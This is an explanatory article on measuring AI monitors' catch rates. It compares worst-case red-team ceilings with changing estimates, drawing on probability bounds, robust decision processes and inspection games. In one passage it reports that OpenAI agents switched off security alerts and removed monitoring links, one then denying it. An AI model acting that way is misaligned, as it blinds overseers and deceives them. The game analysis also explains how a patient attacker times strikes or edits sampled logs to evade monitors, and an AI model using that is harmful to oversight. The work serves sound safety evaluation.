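# Worst-case red-team bounds or estimates of a changing catch rate: two ways to judge AI oversight

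## What is a catch rate, and what would a worst-case test replace?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping it before it does serious harm. A monitor does the checking, and it can be a person who approves commands, a set of fixed rules, or a second AI model that reads what the first one is about to do. A monitor's catch rate is the probability that it stops a catastrophic action before the action takes effect, given that the AI system attempts it. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate.

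Catch rates matter because AI developers now rely heavily on monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents (AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves) that developers run inside their own companies. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

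Catch rates can change over time, and when they do, a past measurement is a poor guide to the future rate. Statisticians call such a rate non-stationary. One way to handle this is to measure the rate repeatedly and model how it changes. Another is to have testers who know everything about the monitor look for the best attack, then treat that attack's success rate as an upper bound on attack success at any time. The dispute is over whether this bound can replace the repeated estimates.

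### A coding agent and its reviewers

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. At first the user was the monitor and had to approve commands one by one. Since August 2026, the default on several subscription plans has been for an AI classifier to approve commands instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets harmless operations, such as reading a file, run unchecked. Before a command that could do real damage runs, a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage blocked and allows those it classifies as false alarms. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of ordinary actions, compared with 8.5% for the first stage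 alone. But they also miss more dangerous actions, 17% instead of 6.6% on a set from real sessions. Any monitor can reach a catch rate of 100% by blocking everything, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and the classifier stopped 937. This is a company's study of its own product, and people may guard a test machine less carefully than their own work, but the gap is very large.

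Together the two publications give these miss rates:

| Monitor | What it had to catch | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Classifier | Dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Human testers | The same commands | 86.4% |
| Classifier, before and after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm | 12%, then 7% |

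A miss rate depends on the attacker as well as the monitor, so none of these figures is *the* miss rate of the classifier. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", since those actions came from agents at work, and it warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic. Some of the spread may come from differences between versions of the classifier, but the choice of attacks also matters a great deal. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, isolated that effect by testing a single monitor against different attack policies, the rules that determine when and how to attack. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the policy.

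Such figures differ from the definition in two further ways. First, the definition concerns catastrophes, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A deleted database is far less harmful, and nobody can measure how often catastrophes are stopped, so every measured rate is a stand-in. Second, the definition requires the monitor to act in time. OpenAI is moving towards checking its frontier training runs and internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An alarm after 30 minutes counts as a catch only if the harm takes longer than that.

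### Why the rate moves

An attacker can learn from being blocked. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude Code's agent receives the refusal with a reason and may try something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The refusals help a well-meaning agent find a safer route, but a hostile agent would learn slightly more from each one about what the classifier stops, so its tenth attempt may have a different chance of getting through than its first. Defenders learn too, which is how the miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

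A monitor can get worse over time. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Users can also let commands skip review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic saw that share grow by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Such rules lower the overall catch rate even if the reviewer stays just as attentive.

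AI agents sometimes weaken the monitoring they are under. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from OpenAI's report. In one, an agent on a repair job switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent migrating a program removed its link to the monitoring system and then denied doing so. By OpenAI's account, both agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission, so a monitor can weaken without anyone attacking it.

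How much oversight misses also depends on the workload, the tasks and the version of the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Even an accurate catch rate from the older, shorter tasks would have been of little use for the new ones. Business users of Claude Code's automatic review ship about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, so more problems would get through at a constant miss rate.

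### What an estimate would need

An evaluator needs dated observations to track a changing catch rate. Some can come from planted tests, which insert harmless imitations of an attack to see whether the monitor catches them, like the swapped prompt in Anthropic's study. Others can come from rechecking activity that the monitor let through. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first screening layer to a further review. The evaluator also needs a model of how the catch rate changes between observations, such as slow drift or a jump at each new release, and a rule for how quickly to discount old results. The result is an estimate of the current catch rate with an error range, and a forecast for the period in which someone has to rely on the monitor.

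Estimating a miss rate precisely takes a lot of data. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Even with no misses, an evaluator needs about 300 independent tests to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. If conditions change every month, the evaluator needs about 300 new tests each month.

More data would not solve the problem of an attacker that learns. Very few records exist of AI systems deliberately trying to defeat a monitor over time, so there is little data for fitting a learning curve. A patient attacker might also behave perfectly until it had a good opportunity, and until then its record would look exactly like a harmless system's.

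### The ceiling

A control evaluation gets around this by having a red team, made up of people or AI systems, play the part of a hostile model. The team knows how the monitor works and tries to get harmful actions past it, and the evaluators record how often the team succeeds.

The argument for using the result as a ceiling is short. Write $m(a)$ for the miss rate of a given monitor against attack policy $a$. An attacker who learns moves through a series of policies $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and so on, and nobody knows how fast. But for every time $t$,

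$$m(a_t) \le \max_a m(a),$$

and there is no $t$ on the right-hand side. An attacker who already knows everything and plays optimally has nothing left to learn, so its success rate needs no time index.

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attacks by one route, 6% by a second and 20% by a third. An attacker who doesn't know these rates might start with the first route and move to the third over a year, and an evaluator who relies on estimates has to keep updating them as the miss rate rises. A red team that finds the third route reports 20% on the first day. That ceiling accounts only for the attacker's learning. A tired reviewer or a new model version changes $m$ itself, so the ceiling still holds after those changes only if the maximum covers them too.

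Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who assume this don't have to keep guessing how much the enemy has learned from lost equipment and bribed clerks.

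The parallel with monitors is good but incomplete. Kerckhoffs's enemy still lacks the key, which is small and easy to change, and it is less obvious what the equivalent of a key is in a monitor. One candidate is the particular internal signals that the monitor watches, which are hidden from the red team in a set of hypothetical safety arguments by Anthropic, although it knows the whole procedure. The parallel is also incomplete because Shannon's maxim assumes only that the enemy knows the system, while the claim about monitors needs an attacker who makes the best possible use of that knowledge. A red team with a few weeks and a limited budget may fall well short of that.

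A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, applied this kind of worst-case thinking to AI oversight. It proposed attacking an oversight procedure directly, rather than hoping the procedure would generalise from familiar cases to new ones. Using the model and setting the procedure is meant for, testers try to produce a version of the model whose actions look good to the overseers, although the testers know from other evidence that they are bad. If a serious attempt fails, under certain conditions, the oversight counts as "locally adequate". This claim is narrower than the inequality suggests, because it covers only one model in one setting. In the discussion under the post, one of the writers wanted to run the test in every situation where he deployed a model. The proposal removes the need to forecast how an attacker learns, but the test may have to be repeated.

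### Why safety cases call for a bound

The demand for ceilings comes largely from people who write safety cases. A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues define it, sets out step by step why a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It has a scope (the conditions under which it holds), objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, and evidence for those arguments. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. The method developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on rules that only prescribed how to design a product. AI companies have begun to adopt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, and by November the company said it had introduced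 them.

"Safe enough" implies a limit, and an argument that risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. A best guess that sits below the limit, with an error range that reaches far above it, would not settle the matter. Anthropic accordingly wants a safety case to end in a checkable conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe", while conceding that a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach. It splits the risk in two:

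$$P(\text{misaligned, catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned}),$$

where "misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first factor is very hard to pin down. The worst-case approach takes the system to be hostile and bounds the second factor, to which the monitor's miss rate contributes.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a monitor with an 11% miss rate were the only barrier, the AI system could attempt to cause such an event no more than about once in a million years without exceeding that limit. A red-team upper bound on a single monitor's miss rate will therefore hardly ever be enough for a safety case, which also needs containment and evidence about the system's aims.

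A worst-case test still has to account for time when setting its scope. The example from Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and requires a new safety case once progress has used up that allowance. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) names monitoring that holds up under red-teaming as a pillar of near-future safety cases. It also says that one assumption, that control measures stay effective over time, is difficult to show and still needs research.

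Critics of the ceiling object that it may be too loose to guide decisions. If real attackers never get beyond the 2% route in the example above, a ceiling of 20% makes the monitor look ten times worse than it is. Critics also object that the red team may not think of every route. If there is a fourth route with a miss rate of 40%, the 20% figure is not an upper bound.

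## When does a bound against the best attacker make timing irrelevant?

The inequality $m(a_t) \le \max_a m(a)$ covers one attempt against a monitor that stays the same. A deployed AI system gets many chances to act, and its monitor works better at some times than at others. Elementary probability can extend the bound to that case, but only under conditions that a real monitor can easily fail to meet.

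### One attempt, at any time

Let $A$ be a set of attacks and $S$ a set of conditions that the monitor can be in: a rested reviewer, a tired one, last month's classifier, this month's. Write $m(a,s)$ for the miss rate when attack $a$ meets a monitor in condition $s$, and let $M$ be the largest of these rates:

$$M = \max_{a \in A,\; s \in S} m(a,s).$$

The maximum runs over pairs. An evaluator who looks for the best attack first and the worst condition afterwards can miss it, as these invented figures show:

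| | Rested reviewer | Tired reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1 | 2% | 3% |
| Route 2 | 1% | 12% |

A red team that tests only the rested reviewer will pick route 1 and report 2%. If the evaluators then try route 1 on a tired reviewer, they get 3% and may conclude that tiredness hardly matters, even though $M$ is 12%.

Now let the attacker choose its moment. Its history is everything it has seen so far, such as which commands the monitor blocked, the reasons that came with the refusals, and who was on duty. Suppose that after every possible history $h$, an attempt made at that point gets past the monitor with probability at most $M$. If the attacker strikes at most once, then

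$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_h P(\text{strikes after } h)\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{strikes after } h) \le M \sum_h P(\text{strikes after } h) \le M.$$

The attacker's plan for when to strike affects only the weights, $P(\text{strikes after } h)$. These add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum of numbers that are each at most $M$ can't exceed $M$. An attacker that waits eleven months for a public holiday and a tired reviewer may do far better than if it struck at random, but it can't do better than $M$.

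### Many attempts

For several attempts, the simplest tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability at most $M$, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) \le N \times M.$$

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent (Doerr, 2018, *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*). The ceiling therefore holds even if the attacker uses each refusal to plan its next attempt.

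A sharper ceiling follows from the assumption about histories. For all $N$ attempts to fail, the monitor must stop the first, then the second given that it stopped the first, and so on. Each of these conditional probabilities is at least $1-M$, so the monitor stops everything with probability at least $(1-M)^N$, and

$$P(\text{at least one success}) \le 1-(1-M)^N.$$

The right-hand side is the figure for $N$ independent attempts that each succeed at rate $M$. Doerr proves a more general version for the total number of successes. If the chance of success never exceeds a cap, whatever happened on earlier attempts, then reaching a given total is no more likely than it would be with independent attempts at the capped rate. So an attacker who adapts has no advantage over one whose attempts succeed independently with probability $M$.

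For a miss rate of 1%, the two ceilings compare as follows:

| Attempts | $N \times M$ | $1-(1-M)^N$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 69 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | no limit | 95% |

The columns nearly agree while $N \times M$ is small, since their difference is at most $(NM)^2/2$. As $N \times M$ grows, the union bound soon becomes useless. The sharper formula remains valid, but the risk it gives can still be high, because a monitor that stops 99% of attempts has about a 50% chance of missing at least one of 69 attempts.

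The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends heavily on how the attempts are related. Suppose there are 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success when considered alone. If they are copies of one command, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance of any success is still 1%. If they are independent, it is 63%. If the monitor works like a combination lock with 100 settings, and the attacker tries them one by one, success is certain. Here the union bound is exact and the sharper formula is wrong, because the chance of success on the next attempt rises with each failure, from 1% at the start to 100% when only one setting remains.

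Cryptographers plan for an attacker who keeps guessing. A message authentication code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows that a message is genuine. Someone without the key can only guess the tag. In a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Dworkin (2005), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, derives the length of the tag from two numbers: how many failed checks the system allows before it retires the key, and what risk of accepting a forgery its users can tolerate. With 1,024 failures and a tolerated risk of about one in a million, the tag needs at least 30 bits, since

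$$2^{10} \times 2^{-30} = 2^{-20} \approx \text{one in a million}.$$

This is the union bound, solved for $M$. The designer of a tag can halve $M$ by adding one bit. Nobody can tune an AI monitor that way, so $N$ is easier to control than $M$.

Claude Code's limits of three refusals in a row and twenty in a session control $N$. The classifier's 11% miss rate from the study with testers is not a true ceiling, but if it were, three attempts would get something through at most 30% of the time, and twenty attempts at most 90% of the time.

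If the first catch ends the attacker's access for good, $N$ is effectively 1. The attacker gets a second attempt only if the first succeeds, so the chance of any success stays at or below $M$ however long the deployment lasts. But this requires one catch to stop every copy of the AI system. If a hundred copies attack before anyone reacts, that counts as a hundred attempts.

### A monitor that slowly gets worse

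Suppose a monitor's miss rate climbs evenly from 0.1% to 1% over 100 occasions, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. An evaluator who knows only the highest rate scores every occasion at 1%.

| Attacker | Actual chance of at least one success | Chance with every occasion scored at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes one attempt at a random time | 0.55% | 1% |
| Makes one attempt at the moment it prefers | 1% | 1% |
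| Makes an attempt on all 100 occasions | 42% | 63% |

The bound equals the true risk for the second attacker, which has one attempt, can tell when the monitor is weakest, and is willing to wait. The first row better describes a fault unrelated to the monitor, such as a model that misbehaves whenever a certain rare kind of task comes up. The bound is nearly twice the true risk for such a fault. An attacker that wants to wait for the weakest moment but can't observe the monitor's condition falls somewhere between the first two rows. In the third row, the bound is 50% higher than the true figure because most of the attempts happened when the monitor was not at its weakest.

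The 63% figure assumes that every occasion takes its worst value at once. Mathematicians have worked out when that assumption is justified, using models called robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, someone makes a series of choices, and each choice leads to a new situation, or state, with known probabilities. In the robust version, the probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and an imagined opponent called nature picks the ones that hurt the decision maker most.

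*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that the worst case depends on how much freedom nature has. Under static rules, nature must stick to its earlier choices, while under dynamic rules it may choose afresh each time. The uncertainty set can also link nature's choices in different states, so that a bad value in one rules out a bad value in another. A set without such links is called rectangular.

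In 2005 Garud Iyengar proved that the worst changing environment is no worse than the worst constant one, for rectangular sets and a decision maker whose rule depends only on the current state. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), the worst environment for such a rule makes the same choice every time, even when it is allowed to vary. Applied to a monitor that follows a fixed rule, this is a more general form of the claim that timing is irrelevant.

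Iyengar also noted that when nature is static, a decision maker can do better by adjusting to what it has seen than by following a fixed rule. Measurement therefore still has value even where the worst-case bound holds.

In the example above, if each occasion's miss rate could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1% regardless of the others, the set would be rectangular and 63% would be the right worst case. If the evaluator knows that the rate follows the steady climb, the occasions are linked and the figure is 42%. Reviewers' shifts also create links, since a night reviewer who is exhausted on Monday may have Tuesday off. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, discusses linked sets, including one nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice". An evaluator who ignores links still gets a valid ceiling, but a higher one than necessary.

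### What the sets must contain

The derivation assumed that the miss rate is at most $M$ after every history. That is true only if three conditions hold for as long as anyone relies on the bound.

First, $A$ must contain every attack that will be available to the attacker during that time. This includes attacks it discovers by trial and error, attacks that need tools it doesn't have yet, and plans whose early steps look harmless but prepare for a later one. If $A$ is that complete, the bound covers everything an attacker could learn about a fixed monitor. Even then, a red team might not find the worst attack in $A$.

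Second, $S$ must contain every condition the monitor will be in. If the monitor decays to a condition outside $S$, the bound no longer applies, and the original test results won't show this. Anthropic's human testers let more through as a session went on, so a bound measured only on fresh testers would have been wrong before the session ended.

The attacker can also change the monitor's condition. OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts during routine work, so "switched off" belongs in $S$ unless something outside the monitor prevents it. The miss rate in that condition is 100%, so including it makes $M$ 100% too. Evaluators who leave a possible condition out of $S$ may get a false bound, but including every condition they can imagine may make the bound too loose to be useful.

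Third, the monitor's random choices must stay secret. If the defender reviews a random tenth of all sessions in full, an attacker who doesn't know which sessions those are faces a one-in-ten chance of review, but one who has seen the list can avoid review. A secret can also leak slowly, as in the lock example, where every failed guess ruled out one setting. The defender can prevent this by making a new random draw for each attempt, or limit the damage by replacing the secret after a set number of failures, as Dworkin's standard does with keys.

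### When the defender can choose too

So far the monitor's strategy was fixed and only the attacker was choosing. The defender also makes choices, for example which activity to review and when, and wants the strategy with the lowest ceiling, so the problem becomes a two-player game.

Suppose an AI system can send data out through either of two channels, and a reviewer has time to check only one but always catches an attack there. If the reviewer always checks channel 1, an attacker who knows this uses channel 2 and succeeds every time. If the reviewer tosses a coin to pick the channel, the attacker succeeds half the time whichever channel it uses, even if it knows the reviewer picks this way.

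The attacker can use a coin as well. If it picks its channel at random, it succeeds half the time whatever the reviewer does. So the reviewer can hold the success rate to 50%, and the attacker can make sure of 50%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way when each player has finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem. With $\sigma$ for the defender's lottery over its options and $\alpha$ for the attacker's,

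$$\min_\sigma \max_\alpha m(\alpha,\sigma) = \max_\alpha \min_\sigma m(\alpha,\sigma).$$

On the left, the defender commits to a lottery first and the attacker replies knowing what it is. On the right, the attacker commits first. Because the two sides are equal, a defender loses nothing by revealing its method, as long as the outcomes of its random draws stay hidden. Without randomness, the order matters. In the two-channel example, a reviewer who must commit to one channel first misses 100% of attacks, while one who replies to the attacker's choice misses none.

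For any defence strategy $\sigma$, the best attacker's success rate is an upper limit on every other attacker's. This ceiling doesn't depend on the theorem, and it holds even in certain games with infinitely many options, where the two sides of the equation can differ. The theorem also shows that some attack strategy achieves at least the lowest ceiling against every defence, so no defence with the same resources can guarantee a lower one.

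### One inspection, three chances

Monitoring becomes more complicated when checks are scarce and the attacker can see them being used up. Arms-control researchers studied this problem during the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered how an inspector should spread inspections over time when they may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

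von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a general version. In a small case, there are three periods and one inspection. The violator wants to break the rules once and can see when the inspector uses the inspection. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and a catch ends the game. The inspector gets +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one, and 0 if the violator obeys the rules throughout. The violator gets the opposite.

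The solution works backwards from the last period. If the inspection is still available then, the inspector certainly uses it, the violator obeys, and the value of the game is 0. If the inspection is gone, the violator violates the rules freely and the value is −1.

Suppose two periods remain, the inspection is still available, and the inspector uses it now with probability $p$. If the violator violates now, the inspector's expected payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. If the violator waits, it can violate freely in the last period if the inspection has been used but must obey otherwise, so the inspector's expected payoff is $-p$. The violator will choose whichever option is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two payoffs equal. This gives $p=1/3$ and a value of −1/3.

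With all three periods left, violating immediately again gives $2p-1$. Waiting gives −1 if the inspector inspects and −1/3 if not, an average of $-p-(1-p)/3$. Setting the two payoffs equal gives $p=1/4$ and a value of −1/2.

So the inspector inspects with probability 1/4 in the first period, 1/3 in the second if the inspection is unused, and 1 in the third if it is still unused. Overall, the inspection falls in the first period a quarter of the time, in the second a quarter of the time, and in the third half the time. The violator's possible plans then work out as follows:

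| Violator's plan | Inspector's expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Strike in period 1 | $\tfrac14(+1)+\tfrac34(-1)=-\tfrac12$ |
| Strike in period 2 | $\tfrac14(-1)+\tfrac34\left[\tfrac13(+1)+\tfrac23(-1)\right]=-\tfrac12$ |
| Strike in period 3, but only if the inspection is gone | $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0)=-\tfrac12$ |
| Strike in period 3 regardless | $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(+1)=0$ |

In the second row, the first term covers the case where the inspection was used in period 1 and the violator can strike safely. The last row reflects a mistake by the violator, who half the time strikes when an inspection is certain. If the violator avoids that mistake, all three periods are equally good, so timing doesn't affect the outcome of the whole game, although it strongly affects whether a particular strike succeeds.

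The violator can also hold the inspector to −1/2. It violates with probability 1/4 in the first period, and with probability 1/3 in the second if the inspection is still available. If the inspection has been used, it always violates. The inspector then expects −1/2 whether or not it inspects in the first period, so neither side can improve on this value.

### Judging the whole run

The inspection game breaks the assumption behind $M$. Once the inspector has used the inspection, the chance of a miss is 100%, so a worst case taken period by period is also 100% and gives no information. The value of the whole game is informative because the violator can't count on the inspection having been used. Under the inspector's schedule, the violator has only a 50% chance of finding the inspection gone by the third period.

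The patient violator in the third row of the table also shows how a catch rate can mislead. It attacks only when the inspection is gone, so every attempt succeeds and its measured catch rate is zero. Yet it does harm only half the time, because in the other half it never finds a safe moment and obeys the rules. An evaluator who looked only at attempted attacks would wrongly conclude that the inspector had no effect.

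The value of −1/2 combines misses with the benefit of catching a violator, so it isn't a probability of harm. For catastrophes, a defender may care only about whether the harm occurs, which corresponds to setting the penalty for a caught violation to zero. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector is then equally likely to use the one inspection in each of the three periods, and a violation succeeds two-thirds of the time. The schedule designed for the game with a penalty would do worse on this measure, because it leaves the first period uninspected three-quarters of the time. It relies on the penalty to deter the violator, which works only if the violator minds being caught.

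By the same formulas, a defender who relies on spot checks alone needs many inspections to reach a low miss rate. With no penalty, $m$ inspections over $n$ periods hold the success rate of a single violation to $1-m/n$. Ten inspections over 100 periods leave that rate at 90%, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 inspections. These figures assume that an inspection never misses a violation in the period it covers. If it caught only 90% of them, the success rate in the three-period game would rise from 67% to 70%.

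The bound can be lower if the violator can't see whether the inspector has used the inspection. With a penalty of 1, the inspector could then choose one of the three periods at random and expect $\tfrac13-\tfrac23=-\tfrac13$ no matter when the violator struck, which is better than −1/2. Without a penalty, secrecy would make no difference, and the violator would still succeed two-thirds of the time.

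However, von Stengel proves that the inspector's best schedule is the same whether or not the inspector learns about violations in periods without an inspection. The schedule also stays the same if the violator plans several violations. With two planned violations of equal worth, the value of the three-period game falls from −1/2 to −3/4. The second violation lowers the value by less than the first because a catch ends the game.

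Announcing the schedule can even help the inspector. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term leadership for an inspector publishing a strategy and committing to it. Leadership makes a difference when a caught violation is bad for the inspector as well as the violator, as it would be for a developer who discovers that its AI system attempted serious harm. Von Stengel shows that under such a commitment, the violator obeys while inspections remain. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, and the violator's penalty is still 1. In the three-period game, the inspector's expected payoff is then −0.8 without the commitment and −0.5 with it.

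A company whose staff can fully review only a few AI sessions a week is in much the same position as the inspector. If its red team tests only a single moment after the week's reviews have run out, it will find that everything gets through. To learn the actual risk, the red team has to play the whole week from the start, without knowing when the reviews will come. Its score should be the number of weeks in which it does harm divided by all the weeks it plays, including those in which it never attacks. Dresher also warned that the violator may tamper with what the inspector samples from. An AI system that can edit the logs reviewers sample from can do the same, so the red team needs that option too.

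## Does a red team's result cap the risk?

Suppose a red team plays whole weeks against a monitor, with every option a real attacker would have, and the best of its forty attacks gets through 6% of the time. The monitor's worst-case miss rate is then at least 6%, and it could be much higher if the team overlooked a stronger attack. A safety case needs an upper bound on the risk, so the red team's result isn't enough.

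Three miss rates matter here. As before, $M$ is the worst case over all attacks and conditions. Let $R$ be the miss rate of the best attack that the red team found, and $D$ the miss rate that an attacker in deployment will achieve. Then

$$R \le M \quad \text{and} \quad D \le M,$$

but these inequalities leave open whether $D$ is above or below $R$. To use $R$ as a ceiling on the real risk, an evaluator has to add a premise:

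$$D \le R.$$

In words, the condition is that the red team does at least as well as any attacker the monitor will face. If this holds, $R$ is a valid ceiling even when $M$ is far higher, but otherwise $R$ can be badly wrong. In AISI's tests of a single monitor, a red team that thought of only the weakest attack policy would have understated the miss rate by a factor of more than 100.

### Why the red team might be the stronger side

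Evaluators support the premise by giving the red team advantages that a real attacker lacks. The usual one is full knowledge of the monitor, including its instructions, thresholds and past decisions. But a team can still fail to make the best use of that knowledge.

Evaluators can also give the red team privileges, such as seeing the monitor's score after every attempt, or rewinding to try again from the same point. This makes the search faster, but a fast search tends to return whatever is easiest to find. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, raises this problem in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming*. It discusses a related kind of test, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. A search that exploits the model's internals may keep finding inputs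 that merely confuse the model, and never reach the ones on which it would deliberately do harm.

A red team can make thousands of attempts, which gives it a large advantage over a real attacker that may lose access the first time it is caught. Those extra attempts don't help with failures that are rare across ordinary use, because deployment involves far more inputs than any test. Redwood Research guesses that a developer could feasibly test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. At that ratio, a failure that will happen about ten times in deployment has only a 1% chance of showing up in the test.

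Finally, developers can train an AI model to attack the monitor and reward it for each success. Training can find attacks that no person would think of. But it only reinforces attacks the model tries at least occasionally, and the model may settle on one that works fairly well and stop trying others.

### What happened to image classifiers

Research on image classifiers provides some history of how well people with full knowledge judge a defence. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many groups then published classifiers built to resist such changes and reported each one's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack. The groups usually ran the attacks themselves and could read every number in the models they attacked.

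In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 of these models in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, often by more than ten percentage points, and found several defences to be broken.

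So knowledge and privileges did not produce a ceiling on the risk, even though the conditions favored the testers. The rules limited how far each pixel could change, anyone could check whether an attack had worked, and the testers could calculate from the classifier which changes would help. An attacker who acts through a coding agent has far more open-ended options. However, the groups were testing their own inventions and had reason to stop early, so an independent red team rewarded for each success might do better. Croce and Hein's lower figures are only the best results from four attacks, and a fifth could lower them again.

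*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points to a likely reason for such results: protection against one way of searching for failures generally transfers poorly to another. Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

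### How many trials does a figure need?

A red team also has to measure the attacks it does find. If an attack has a true miss rate of $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit after a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on this attack's miss rate |
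| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A short run of trials is a poor way to rule out an attack. An attack with a true miss rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no misses in 100 trials, so a team that drops any attack after 100 trials without a miss will discard more than a third of such attacks.

The limit also applies to only one attack. If a team runs 300 different attacks once each and sees no misses, the result caps their average miss rate at about 1%. Any one of them could still work half the time and have failed its single trial by chance. If 300 copies of one command all succeed or fail together, they count as a single trial.

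Choosing the best of many attacks causes an error in the other direction. Suppose a team has 50 attacks, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tries each one 100 times. The highest observed miss rate will be 3% or 4% in about 83% of such exercises, and 2% or lower in fewer than 2%. By chance alone, the team would usually report three or four times the true rate.

The remedy is to re-test the chosen attack on cases that weren't used to choose it. In 1,000 new trials, an attack that evades detection 1% of the time would produce about ten misses, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.7% on its miss rate.

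The noise that inflates the top score can also make the team underestimate the risk, by hiding a better attack. Suppose one of the 50 attacks has a true miss rate of 3% and the rest are at 1%. About 41% of the time, the 3% attack will have at most two misses in its 100 trials while some other attack has three or more. The team then re-tests the wrong attack and reports a miss rate of about 1%. It would do better to re-test the top five or ten attacks.

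Capping all 50 attacks at once takes many more trials. Under the union bound, the team must divide its 5% allowance for error by 50, leaving 0.1% for each attack. A limit of 1% then requires about 690 clean trials per attack, or about 34,000 in total. Even then, the limit covers only those 50 attacks, not routes that nobody thought of.

### Failures too rare to find

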